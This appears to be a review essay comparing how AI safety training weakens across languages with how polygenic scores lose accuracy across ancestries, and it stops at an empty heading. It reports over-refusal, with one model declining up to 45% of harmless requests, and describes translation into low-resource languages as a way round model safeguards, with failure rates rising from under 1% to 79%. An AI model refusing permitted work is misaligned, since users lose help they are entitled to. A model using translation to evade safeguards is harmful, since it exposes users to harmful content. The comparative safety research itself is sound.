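# Predicting how AI safety training weakens across languages and cultures

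## Background: safety training, refusal and polygenic scores

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text from very large collections of writing, and companies offer them as assistants in dozens of languages. Before release, developers use safety training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and follow set values, but the training data are mostly in English. So a developer who has measured how often a model refuses harmful requests in ten languages still has to predict the rate in an eleventh, for which there may be no test prompts and no staff who can read the replies.

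Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 is an example of what a developer reports. The company tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and published one pooled figure for all seven. When the model ran without a product's standing instructions, 94.67% of its replies did not assist with the harm. If each language supplied an equal share of the prompts, that figure fits a model that scores about 95% in every language, but also one that scores 100% in six and 63% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that the second case is the true one, but the pooled figure cannot rule it out, and it gives no information about languages that were not tested.

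Geneticists face a statistically similar problem. They predict traits from DNA using formulas derived mostly from people of European ancestry, and the predictions are less accurate for everyone else. They have measured this loss of accuracy and broken it down by cause.

### How safety training works

A model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. This gives it grammar, facts and some ability in every language the text contains. Pretraining does not make the model a dependable assistant or teach it to decline particular requests. Developers add those behaviours in post-training, which includes safety training.

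One method of safety training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with the replies they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. They pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with useful answers. In preference training, the model produces two replies to the same request, and a person or another model marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

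All of these methods need labelled examples, and most languages have hardly any. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most of the methods were designed for English and rely on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives three reasons why the shortage is hard to fix. Recruiting native speakers willing to do such sensitive work is slow and expensive. Machine translation keeps the people, places and organisations named in the English text. Strong models often refuse to translate harmful prompts.

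Developers therefore rely on training in one language carrying over to others. A model that has learned to refuse in English will usually refuse in other languages to some degree, though Neuwinger and colleagues note that the effect is weaker in languages with very little text. The portability of a trained behaviour is the extent to which it keeps working outside the language it was trained in.

### Refusal and over-refusal

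A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, and the refusal rate is the share of requests of a given kind that it declines. Researchers rarely read all the replies. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used GPT-4o-mini to label them. In a human check of 600 examples, its labels were right 92.5% of the time. It mistook other replies for refusals more often than the reverse, so this method probably overstates refusal rates somewhat.

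A reply can also be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of test prompts for African languages, has a separate category, deflection, for off-target or incoherent replies. Without it, a model that barely handles a language could pass for a safe one because its answers to harmful requests are useless. A reply can also count as both a refusal and a harmful answer. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then gave details on making an injection safer, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies. So the refusal rate and the unsafe response rate (the share of harmful requests answered with harmful content) need not add up to 100%.

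Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts but would be useless. To measure over-refusal, Neuwinger and colleagues built harmless twins of harmful prompts by replacing the harmful phrase with an innocent one and keeping the rest of the sentence. On two test sets of translated prompts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% and 0.5% of the harmful requests, but it also declined 32% and 45% of the twins. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT gave unsafe answers more often (4.2% and 3.2%) but declined far fewer twins (3.2% and 7.5%). Anyone who looked only at the harmful prompts would rank GPT-OSS first and miss its higher over-refusal. Safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true over-refusal is probably lower.

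Counting refusals of both harmful and harmless requests matters even more when comparing languages. A model that refuses less in Khmer than in English may just follow its training less well in Khmer in general. For this reason, Aziz and colleagues measured the two refusal rates separately, and they also subtracted the harmless rate from the harmful one. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 80 points, while a model that refuses everything scores zero.

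### How studies sort languages by resources

English made up 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers draw training text. Turkish made up 1.3%, Persian 0.7% and Arabic 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). Few developers publish each language's share of their models' training text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates these shares by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and identifying the language of each. The widely used open models in that test leaned strongly towards English.

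Languages with less text online also tend to have less varied text. *FineWeb2* (2025) is a web dataset that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia-related sites, and the Bible accounts for most of that. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from scripture, but its training data will include few everyday requests, harmful or not.

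Studies commonly rank languages by how much data they have, in one of two ways. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into classes from 0 to 5, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure raw text and the number of datasets in two large catalogues to measure labelled data. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, with about a billion speakers and almost no data of either kind. The second way is by share of web text. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. By that rule, none of the seven languages in the Fable 5.1 test is low-resource.

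Neither ranking follows the number of speakers. For example, Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Benin, has more native speakers than Polish but is two classes below it, according to figures collected in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026). The last column below applies the web-share rule to the languages that Aziz and colleagues included.

| Language | Native speakers | Resource class (0 to 5) | Tier by web share |
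|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | high |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | low |
| Polish | 40 million | 4 | high |
| Thai | 20.7 million | 3 | medium |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | not included |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | not included |

*AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trains models further on African languages, found about 258 million tokens (words or word fragments) of Yoruba in three large collections. The same collections had 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili and 5.3 billion of Afrikaans, which has far fewer native speakers than Yoruba. The project repeated the Yoruba text five times to give it a weight similar to the other languages.

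Studies apply the resource labels differently. Ivanova points out that Polish was presented as a mid- or low-resource language in PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. Aziz and colleagues, who extended the same set, count Polish as high-resource. The two rankings can also differ. For example, Dutch and Korean are both in class 4, but by web share Dutch is high-resource and Korean is medium-resource.

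A bigger problem for safety training is that web share counts only raw text. Persian is among the twenty or so most common languages on the web, and one Persian collection holds 72.9 billion tokens. Yet Mortazavi and colleagues call Persian "annotation-scarce" and find that it lacks preference data, among other things. A ranking by web share therefore can't show whether a language with plenty of pretraining text has little data for the stage that teaches refusal.

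### Genome-wide association studies and polygenic scores

Human DNA differs from person to person at millions of known positions, mostly by a single letter. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. A genome-wide association study records the variants and a trait, such as height or a disease, in a large group of people, then tests each variant for a link to the trait. For a disease, the study checks whether the variant is more frequent among people who have the condition than among people who do not, as *Polygenic Risk Scores in Dilated Cardiomyopathy* explains. Common variants usually have small effects, so the studies need very many participants. They also need a strict threshold for significance, because with a million tests many variants would appear linked to the trait by chance.

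The result is a list of variants with an estimated effect for each. These effects are associations, and *Genetic Polymorphisms in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a review, stresses that finding the variant that causes a difference takes further work. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium, so a variant on the list may have no effect itself but be near one that does. This hardly matters for prediction within the same population.

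A polygenic score turns the list into a prediction for one person. Multiply the number of copies the person carries of each variant by that variant's estimated effect, and add up the results:

score = (effect 1 × copies 1) + (effect 2 × copies 2) + … 

In an invented example, three variants affect height by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 centimetres per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5 centimetres. Real scores may add up many more terms, but they still capture only part of a person's susceptibility. In *Polygenic risk scores*, Lewis and Vassos (2020) judged that the scores have little power to identify who in the general population will fall ill.

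The usual measure of accuracy is R², the squared correlation between score and trait. It is 0 when the score does not predict the trait at all and 1 when it predicts the trait perfectly. Relative accuracy is R² in the target population divided by R² in the population where the score was built. If R² is 0.08 in the target population and 0.20 in the original one, the relative accuracy is 0.4.

Polygenic scores are nearly always developed in people of European ancestry. As of February 2023, 95.2% of participants in genome-wide association studies were European, according to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, an article on the vocabulary of clinical genetics. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, cite an earlier comparison over many traits in which accuracy relative to Europeans was about 0.63 in people of South Asian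 ancestry, 0.50 in people of East Asian ancestry and 0.22 in people of African ancestry. Another comparison they cite puts the African figure at about 0.36, so it evidently depends on which traits and scores are compared.

More data from the same population does not fix this relative loss of accuracy. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, increasing the size of the European study from 100,000 to 300,000 people raised accuracy by the same proportion in every group, so relative accuracy did not change. A developer planning to add a large batch of English safety data has reason to ask whether it would similarly strengthen refusal in every language but leave the relative differences unchanged.

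### Why compare the two

Both fields apply something learned on one group to groups that were scarcely sampled. A geneticist applies effect estimates from Europeans to a patient in Lagos, and a developer relies on refusals learned in English when a user writes in Yoruba. Each could measure the loss directly with enough data from the target group, but the lack of such data caused the problem in the first place. Genetics has gone further in one respect that is worth borrowing. Wang and colleagues derived a formula that predicts relative accuracy from quantities one can largely estimate in advance, and that shows how much each cause contributes to the loss.

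The analogy is imperfect. A polygenic score is a sum of terms that can each be inspected, and a language model is not. The measures also differ. Research on language models mostly reports a refusal gap, which is the refusal rate in English or another well-covered language minus the rate in the target language. If those rates are 90% and 45%, the gap is 45 percentage points, while the ratio, which is closer to relative accuracy, is 0.5. But a refusal rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can raise it by refusing indiscriminately, whereas a score that carries no information has an R² of zero. The difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which Aziz and colleagues use, is a better counterpart to accuracy.

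The comparison with polygenic scores is statistical and does not imply that languages, cultures or values follow DNA. Children learn the language spoken around them whatever their ancestry. Even within genetics, the choice of groups is partly arbitrary. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* (Kaplan and Fullerton, 2022) describes continuing uncertainty in the field about which facets of population structure matter to health, decades after the geneticist Richard Lewontin concluded that racial classification has "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". The boundaries between languages are also blurred. Speakers of Tajik and Iranian Persian can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic script and has far less text, so a refusal rate measured in Persian may not hold for Tajik.

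## How genetics explains the loss of accuracy between populations

The relative accuracies given earlier come from a 2019 comparison of 17 traits. They amount to average losses of 37% in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% in those of East Asian ancestry and 78% in those of African ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to behaviour. It found average losses of 46%, 69% and 72% for the same three groups, across 47 traits in UK Biobank, a British research database with about 500,000 volunteers. The groups rank in the same order in both studies, but the size of the loss depends on the traits and on how researchers build the scores.

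Many scores predict little to begin with, so a loss of this size can leave them with almost no accuracy. In *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations*, scores built from European data had an average R² of 0.007 across 32 traits in a Ugandan cohort. The highest R² was 0.036, for average platelet size.

A genetic score could lose accuracy in a new population for several reasons. The same variants might have different effects in the two populations, for instance because people live in different conditions. Genetic differences might account for less of the trait's variation in one population than in the other. Even if the causes are the same in both, the score might predict poorly because its variants are rarer in the target population or less strongly correlated with the causal variants there. A single accuracy figure is not enough to tell these explanations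 apart.

### The relative accuracy formula

Wang and colleagues separate them with a formula for relative accuracy. They work with the ratio of two accuracies because predicting either one outright would require the number of variants that cause the trait, which nobody can estimate precisely. That number cancels out of the ratio. Let population 1 be the one that supplied the data for the score and population 2 the target. Then

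relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (H₂ / H₁) × T² × (V₁ / V₂)

The effect correlation, ρ, measures how closely the effects of the same causal variants agree between the two populations. ρ is squared because R² is a squared correlation. A variant that affects the trait in only one population counts as having an effect of zero in the other, which lowers ρ.

H is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. A score can predict only that share. If heritability is 0.5 in population 1 and 0.4 in population 2, accuracy falls by a fifth even if nothing else differs between them.

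T compares how strongly the score and the trait vary together in the two populations:

T = Σ r₁r₂ √[p₂(1 − p₂) / p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ Σ r₁²

The sums run over the variants in the score. The frequency of a variant is p, and p(1 − p) measures how much people differ at that position. It is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when the variant is very rare. Linkage disequilibrium is measured by r, the correlation between a variant in the score and the causal variant it stands in for. If r² is 0.8 in population 1 and 0.6 in population 2, the stand-in explains 25% less of the trait's variation in population 2, although the causal variant and its effect are the same in both.

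V is the variance of the score, or how widely people's scores spread. R² equals the squared covariance of score and trait divided by the product of their variances. T² accounts for the covariances, and V₁ / V₂ corrects for any difference in the spread of scores between the two populations.

A geneticist can estimate some of these terms without any data on the trait in the target population. Frequencies and linkage disequilibrium come from public reference collections, such as the 1000 Genomes Project, which holds DNA from about 500 people in each of the ancestry groups used in the study. Because the causal variants are unknown, Wang and colleagues average over possible ones, counting every variant that lies within 100,000 DNA letters of a variant in the score and has an r² above 0.45 with it. The effect correlation and the heritability are harder to estimate because they require both DNA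 and trait measurements from the target population. Without those data, the formula gives only the part of the loss that comes from frequencies and linkage disequilibrium. A developer with an untested language would face a similar limit, since some causes of a refusal gap might be measurable from text alone and others only from the model's replies.

### A worked example with two variants

A hypothetical score has two variants, A and B, with equal weights. In population 1, both have a frequency of 50%, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 for each. A has the same frequency in population 2, but B's is only about 4%, so its p(1 − p) is 0.04.

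If the frequencies change but linkage disequilibrium does not, the square roots in T are √(0.25 / 0.25) = 1 for A and √(0.04 / 0.25) = 0.4 for B. T is therefore (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, and T² is 0.49. The scores also vary less in population 2, so V₁ / V₂ is (0.25 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.04) = 1.724. Multiplying T² by V₁ / V₂ gives 0.845.

That is a small loss for a variant that has almost disappeared. It is small because the formula assumes that each causal variant accounts for the same share of the trait's variation in both populations, whatever its frequency. B is rarer in population 2, so it must have a larger effect per copy there. The score still uses the weight per copy from population 1, which is too small for B relative to A. If A and B had become rarer in the same proportion, their relative weights would still be right and the factor would be 1.

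If r² falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for both variants, r₁r₂ is √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.693. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.866, which squares to 0.75. An effect correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.81. If heritability stays the same, relative accuracy is 0.845 × 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.51. A score with an R² of 0.20 in population 1 would then have an R² of about 0.10 in population 2.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each cause's share of the total logarithm is its share of the loss.

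| Cause | Change from population 1 to 2 | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant frequencies | B falls from 50% to about 4% | 0.845 | −0.169 | 25% |
| Linkage disequilibrium | r² falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.288 | 43% |
| Effect correlation | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.211 | 32% |
| Heritability | none | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All together | | 0.513 | −0.667 | 100% |

Published studies usually calculate the share differently. They divide the loss that frequencies and linkage disequilibrium would cause on their own by the observed loss. In the example, those two causes alone would give a relative accuracy of 0.634, a loss of 0.366. The full loss is 0.487, so their share is 75%, compared with 68% on the log scale. The same method gives the effect correlation a share of 39%, so the two shares add up to 114%. The total exceeds 100% because each share is calculated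 as if its cause acted alone, and a 19% cut removes less from an accuracy that other causes have already reduced. So a published figure of 75% for linkage disequilibrium and frequency does not mean that the other causes account for only 25%.

### Testing the formula on simulated traits

Wang and colleagues first tested the formula on simulated traits, using real DNA from 351,983 UK Biobank participants. In each run they picked 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 variants at random as the causes, made their effects perfectly correlated across all ancestry groups, and set heritability to 0.25 or 0.5 in every group. They then ran a genome-wide association study on 313,284 of the European participants. They left the causal variants out of that study, so the scores relied on neighbouring variants, as real scores usually do.

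Relative accuracy averaged about 91% in people of South Asian ancestry, 77% in people of East Asian ancestry and 46% in people of African ancestry. A score can therefore lose more than half its accuracy in a population where the trait has exactly the same causes.

The formula predicted these results well. When the researchers gave it the true causal variants, its average predictions differed from the simulated results by −4.5% to +2.5%. With candidate causes, which are all that is available for a real trait, the differences ranged from −5.3% to +5.2%. A simpler version, which treats the variants in the score as the causes and so accounts only for differences in frequency, overestimated relative accuracy by about 4% in South Asian ancestry but by 103% in African ancestry. Differences in linkage disequilibrium therefore contribute more to the loss than differences in frequency.

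The formula assumes a certain strength for the link between a variant's frequency and its effect. When the researchers made this link weaker, the version of the formula with candidate causes predicted relative accuracies that were too low, by about 2 percentage points in South Asian, 6.5 in East Asian and 8.5 in African ancestry. The formula then overestimates how much of the loss comes from frequencies and linkage disequilibrium, so the shares it gives for real traits are best read as upper limits.

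### How much of the real loss the formula explains

Wang and colleagues' real data covered five measurements (height, body mass index, two kinds of cholesterol and triglycerides) and three diseases (asthma, type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure). Relative accuracy averaged 72% in South Asian, 64% in East Asian and 24% in African ancestry, well below the simulated figures. In African ancestry, linkage disequilibrium and frequency explained 70 to 80% of the loss for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, and about 72% for height. They explained only 38% of the loss for height in East Asian ancestry and 24% in South Asian ancestry.

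The African participants in UK Biobank live in Britain, often in conditions similar to those of the European participants. Wang and colleagues point out that this similarity may hide differences in genetic effects that would appear between people living on different continents.

Two later studies applied the formula to other traits. Alemu and colleagues used scores with about 2.9 million variants, whereas Wang and colleagues used only the variants with the strongest evidence. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) covers smoking and drinking in 217,812 participants of All of Us, a US research programme. The table gives averages. "Share explained" is the share of the loss that linkage disequilibrium and frequency would cause on their own.

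| Study | Traits | African ancestry: relative accuracy | African ancestry: share explained | East Asian ancestry: relative accuracy | East Asian ancestry: share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | 8 measurements and diseases | 24% | 86% | 64% | 57% |
| Alemu and colleagues | 47, including behaviour | 28% | 83% | 31% | 33% |
| Saunders and colleagues | 5 for smoking and drinking (2 in East Asian ancestry) | 4% | 84% | 22.5% | 67% |

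The studies agree closely on African ancestry and poorly on East Asian ancestry. In Alemu and colleagues' data, linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency alone predict a relative accuracy of 79% in East Asian ancestry, close to the 77% in the earlier simulations, but the observed figure is 31%. Other factors therefore cause most of the loss in East Asian ancestry for their traits. The same is true in South Asian ancestry, where they estimate that linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency explain 25% of the loss.

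The agreement on African ancestry is also less reassuring than it looks, because when accuracy falls almost to zero, any cause that removes most of it will appear to explain nearly all of the loss. For smoking and drinking, linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency alone predict a relative accuracy of about 19%, but Saunders and colleagues observed 3.8%. The formula therefore accounts for 84% of the loss but overestimates the remaining accuracy fivefold. On the log scale of the worked example, these two causes account for only about half of the loss.

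Saunders and colleagues checked the role of linkage disequilibrium in a second way. Chromosomes exchange segments when eggs and sperm form, and this recombination breaks up the correlations between neighbouring variants. Where recombination is rare, linkage disequilibrium is more similar across populations, so scores should carry over better. The researchers sorted the variants in each score into four groups by recombination rate. Relative accuracy was 30% lower in the highest-rate group than in the lowest-rate group for African ancestry, and 72% lower for East Asian ancestry. But even in the lowest-rate group, relative accuracy was only 2.7% for African ancestry and 26% for East Asian ancestry, so linkage disequilibrium cannot be the whole explanation.

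Some of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from causes that can't be found in European data. A variant in the gene *ALDH2* that is common in people of East Asian ancestry and extremely rare in everyone else has a large effect on how the body handles alcohol. Mainly because of this variant, a score for weekly drinks that used East Asian data predicted drinking far better in East Asian participants than any other drinking score did in any group. A larger European study would hardly help, since almost none of its participants would carry the variant.

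Heritability helps explain the loss of accuracy for some traits. When Alemu and colleagues added it to the formula for height in people of African ancestry, the share of the loss explained rose to nearly 100%. For most traits, though, they had too few non-European participants to estimate heritability precisely. For LDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry, the share was well above 100%, which means that the score loses less accuracy than the formula predicts. Adding heritability did not remove this excess.

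A score can also include patterns that help prediction in the original population but don't reflect any effect of a person's own variants. Parents pass on their DNA and also raise their children, so a variant can appear to affect a trait when part of the association comes from the home environment. Regional differences in both ancestry and living conditions can also create misleading associations. Studies within families largely avoid this problem because children inherit their parents' variants at random. For body mass index in African ancestry, relative accuracy was 0.05 with ordinary scores and 0.34 with scores from family studies. This was the only difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The family scores also come from smaller samples, and in African ancestry, Alemu and colleagues could not distinguish the accuracy of 19 of the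 24 from zero. The body mass index result therefore shows that these patterns can reduce portability, but there is little evidence yet that they do so for many traits.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the kind of trait. In UK Biobank, relative accuracy for blood measurements averaged 0.36 in African, 0.62 in East Asian and 0.65 in South Asian ancestry. For cognition and education, the figures were 0.12, 0.15 and 0.43, respectively. Alemu and colleagues suggest that behaviour is more sensitive to culture and social conditions, which may change what a variant does. This is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

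### Portability along the genome

An average over the whole genome can hide regions where a genetic score stays accurate in another population. *Mapping the relative accuracy of cross-ancestry prediction* (Lupi, Vazquez and de los Campos, 2024) estimates relative accuracy region by region with a method called MC-ANOVA.

The method needs DNA data but no trait data. It divides the genome into short segments, on average 45,000 letters long with about 12 measured variants. Within each segment, it picks a few variants at random, treats them as the causes of an imaginary trait and gives them random effects. It uses data from 230,000 Europeans to find the weights that best predict that trait from the remaining variants in and around the segment. It then applies the same weights to another ancestry group and divides the R² in that group by the R² in Europeans to get the segment's relative accuracy.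 It repeats this many times with new random causes and averages the results. Because the imaginary causes have the same effects in every group, any loss of accuracy must come from differences in variant frequencies and linkage disequilibrium.

Over the whole genome, predicted relative accuracy averaged 0.77 in South Asian, 0.56 in East Asian, 0.34 in Caribbean and 0.27 in African ancestry. It varied a great deal between segments of the genome. In African ancestry, most segments had low values, but accuracy carried over well in some.

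Lupi and colleagues then checked the maps against real scores for six traits. They split each score into four parts according to the predicted portability of the segments containing its variants, from "very low" to "high". For height, the correlation between score and trait was 0.30 lower in African than in European ancestry for the "very low" part, but only 0.06 lower for the "high" part. Most of the other traits followed the same pattern. Allele frequencies and linkage disequilibrium explained less of the overall loss for blood glucose than for the other traits.

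The maps show that researchers can identify which parts of a predictor are likely to work in a new population without measuring the trait there. They cannot reveal differences in effects between populations, because the method assumes there are none.

### Genetic distance as a predictor

Genetic distance alone doesn't predict how much accuracy is lost, which is why formulas and maps are needed. A common measure of distance is F_ST, roughly the share of genetic variation that lies between two populations rather than within them. In Lupi and colleagues' data, the Caribbean group is only slightly farther from Europeans than the East Asian group is (F_ST of 0.102 versus 0.095), but its predicted relative accuracy is much lower (0.34 versus 0.56).

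Natural selection is another reason distance can mislead. Yair and Coop (2022), in *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection*, studied traits for which a middle value is best, and assumed that the best value and the effects of all variants are the same in both populations. Even then, scores can carry over poorly. Selection for a middle value tends to remove the rarer version at each position that affects the trait, and it removes variants with large effects fastest. New mutations then replace the lost variation separately in each population. Over time, the two populations keep the same average trait value, but different variants account for the variation in each.

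Yair and Coop give an approximation for the share of the original variation that survives in a descendant population, for variants of a given effect size:

share remaining ≈ exp[−F_ST × (1 + S/4)]

S measures how strongly selection acts on a variant, and it grows with the square of the variant's effect. At an F_ST of 0.1, about 90% of the variation remains without selection, compared with about 70% when S = 10. Genome-wide F_ST mostly reflects positions not under selection, so it understates the change at the positions that affect the trait.

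Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, found a much closer link between distance and accuracy. They derived scores for 84 traits from 371,018 people in UK Biobank labelled as white British, and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. They placed everyone on a 20-dimensional map where people with similar DNA lie close together, and measured each person's distance from the centre of the British sample instead of comparing groups. The correlation between this distance and the estimated accuracy of a person's scores averaged −0.95 across the traits.

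Accuracy also fell with genetic distance within ancestry groups. Among people of European ancestry, it was 14% lower in the tenth furthest from the British sample than in the closest tenth. For height, the closest tenth of Hispanic participants had the same estimated accuracy as the furthest tenth of Europeans. Distance can also be calculated for the 6% of participants whom the usual methods could not assign to any group. These are good reasons to use a continuous distance instead of ancestry labels.

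The −0.95 correlation, however, is with estimated accuracy, which is calculated without using anyone's actual trait. For each person, the model gives a range of plausible genetic values for the trait. Accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of that range's variance to the overall genetic variance, so a narrow range means high accuracy. Ding and colleagues assume that variants have the same effects in everyone, so the range widens mainly because a person's DNA differs from the DNA in the training data. The distance measures almost the same thing, so the method almost guarantees a strong correlation. Ding and colleagues describe these estimates as an upper limit on real accuracy, partly because they leave out differences in effects and causal variants missing from the training data.

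The accuracy estimate can miss the effect of a variant that the score leaves out. For example, one variant common in people of African ancestry strongly affects the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, but it is so rare in the British sample that the score does not include it. In Los Angeles, neutrophil counts fell slightly with genetic distance while the scores rose. The model had no information about the variant, so it overestimated the score's accuracy for African American participants.

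Ding and colleagues made one check against a measured trait, height. They sorted the Los Angeles participants into 20 bins by distance and compared the scores with height in each bin. The squared correlation between score and height fell as distance increased, and the correlation between this measure of accuracy and distance was −0.92 across the bins. Saunders and colleagues found a similar pattern for their smoking and drinking scores from European data, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.96 across 20 bins. For a score from African data that predicts whether someone has ever smoked regularly, the correlation was only −0.33.

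### What distance leaves unexplained

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, tested how well genetic distance predicts the error for one person. (The lead author is a different Wang from the one behind the 2020 formula.) They derived scores for 15 traits from 336,923 people in UK Biobank and used them to predict the traits of 69,500 others. For each person, they squared the difference between the predicted and measured values. They then fitted a flexible curve relating these squared errors to distance, and found that distance explained 0.51% of the variation in the errors for height.

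Social conditions explained the variation in error about as well as genetic distance did. The Townsend index, a measure of material deprivation, explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation, depending on the trait, and for most traits it explained more than genetic distance. For 11 of the 15 traits, predictions became steadily worse as deprivation increased.

The trend also differed by trait. Accuracy for height fell fairly steadily as distance from the original sample increased, while accuracy for traits related to white blood cells dropped almost to zero at a short distance. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that the variants' effects on these traits had changed, perhaps because different diseases have put different pressures on the immune system. To test this, they estimated the effects again in the people closest to the original sample. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell,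 31.7% of the variants in the score had an effect in the opposite direction, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, which have similar heritability. This supports the idea that effects on immune traits are less stable, though the test does not show that selection is the reason.

Different measures of accuracy can give opposite trends for the same trait. For white blood cell count, R² fell towards zero with distance, but the squared errors became smaller. This can happen if the trait varies less among more distant people. Most of them are then close to the average, so the errors will be small even if the score is useless.

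Predicting disease raises a similar problem. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured precision, the share of people flagged by the score who have the disease, and recall, the share of people with the disease who are flagged. For asthma, precision and recall followed similar trends. For type 2 diabetes, precision stayed roughly constant at medium and large genetic distances, while recall generally rose. The researchers flagged everyone above a fixed cut-off set in the original British sample. If scores run higher in more distant groups, the same cut-off flags more people, so recall can rise even if the score is no better at telling patients from healthy people. Similarly, a language model that refuses indiscriminately can have a higher refusal rate without being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

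### How a strong group trend can fit weak individual prediction

The correlation of −0.95 and the explained share of 0.5% are compatible because they measure different things. Ding and colleagues' correlation concerns expected accuracy, which reflects how uncertain the model should be about a person's genetic value. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured realised error, which also includes the effects of diet, illness, measurement mistakes and everything else the score does not capture. Two people with the same genetic distance and expected accuracy can have very different errors, because one happens to be close to the predicted height and the other is not.

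A score can lose most of its accuracy between two groups even when group membership explains very little of the variation in individual errors. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1, and a score has an R² of 0.20 in people close to the original sample and 0.05 in people far from it. Relative accuracy is 0.25, so the score has lost three quarters of its accuracy. The average squared error is 0.80 in the close group and 0.95 in the distant one, but individual squared errors within each group range from almost zero to several times the average. If the errors follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, knowing a person's group explains only about 0.4% of the variation in squared error, which is about as little as Wang, Lin and colleagues found for height.

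By contrast, averaging over hundreds or thousands of people in a bin cancels most of the individual noise and makes the trend visible. A correlation across 20 bins then measures how regular that trend is, but not how much it matters for any one person. Distance can therefore predict a group's average accuracy well even when it predicts a particular patient's error poorly.

Noise explains why the 0.5% is so low, but not why deprivation predicts accuracy as well as genetic distance does, since it affects both equally. It also can't explain why accuracy for white blood cells collapses at distances where accuracy for height has barely changed, because each of those figures is already an average over 278 people. Predicting the loss for a new group therefore requires knowing something about the trait and people's living conditions, as well as their genetic distance.

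## How refusal of harmful requests varies by language

The gap in refusal rates between English and other languages was very large when researchers first measured it in 2023. Some current models rarely give unsafe answers in any tested language, and some are safer in other languages than in English. Others give unsafe answers many times more often when a request is not in English.

### Early results

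Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that translation raised the failure rate of the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the rate stayed below 15% in high-resource languages.

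Deng and colleagues (2024) built MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. They distinguished people who deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards from people who simply write in their own language. Even in the second case, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models are less safe and follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. Preference training also seems to have helped high-resource languages more. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, cites an early estimate that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but by only 20% in low-resource ones. If both groups had started with the same rate of harmful output, the low-resource languages would have ended up with about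 1.5 times as much. In the simulated genetic scores, by contrast, a larger European study raised accuracy by the same proportion in every population.

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so a figure like 79% is no guide to what a current model does.

### A test in 60 languages

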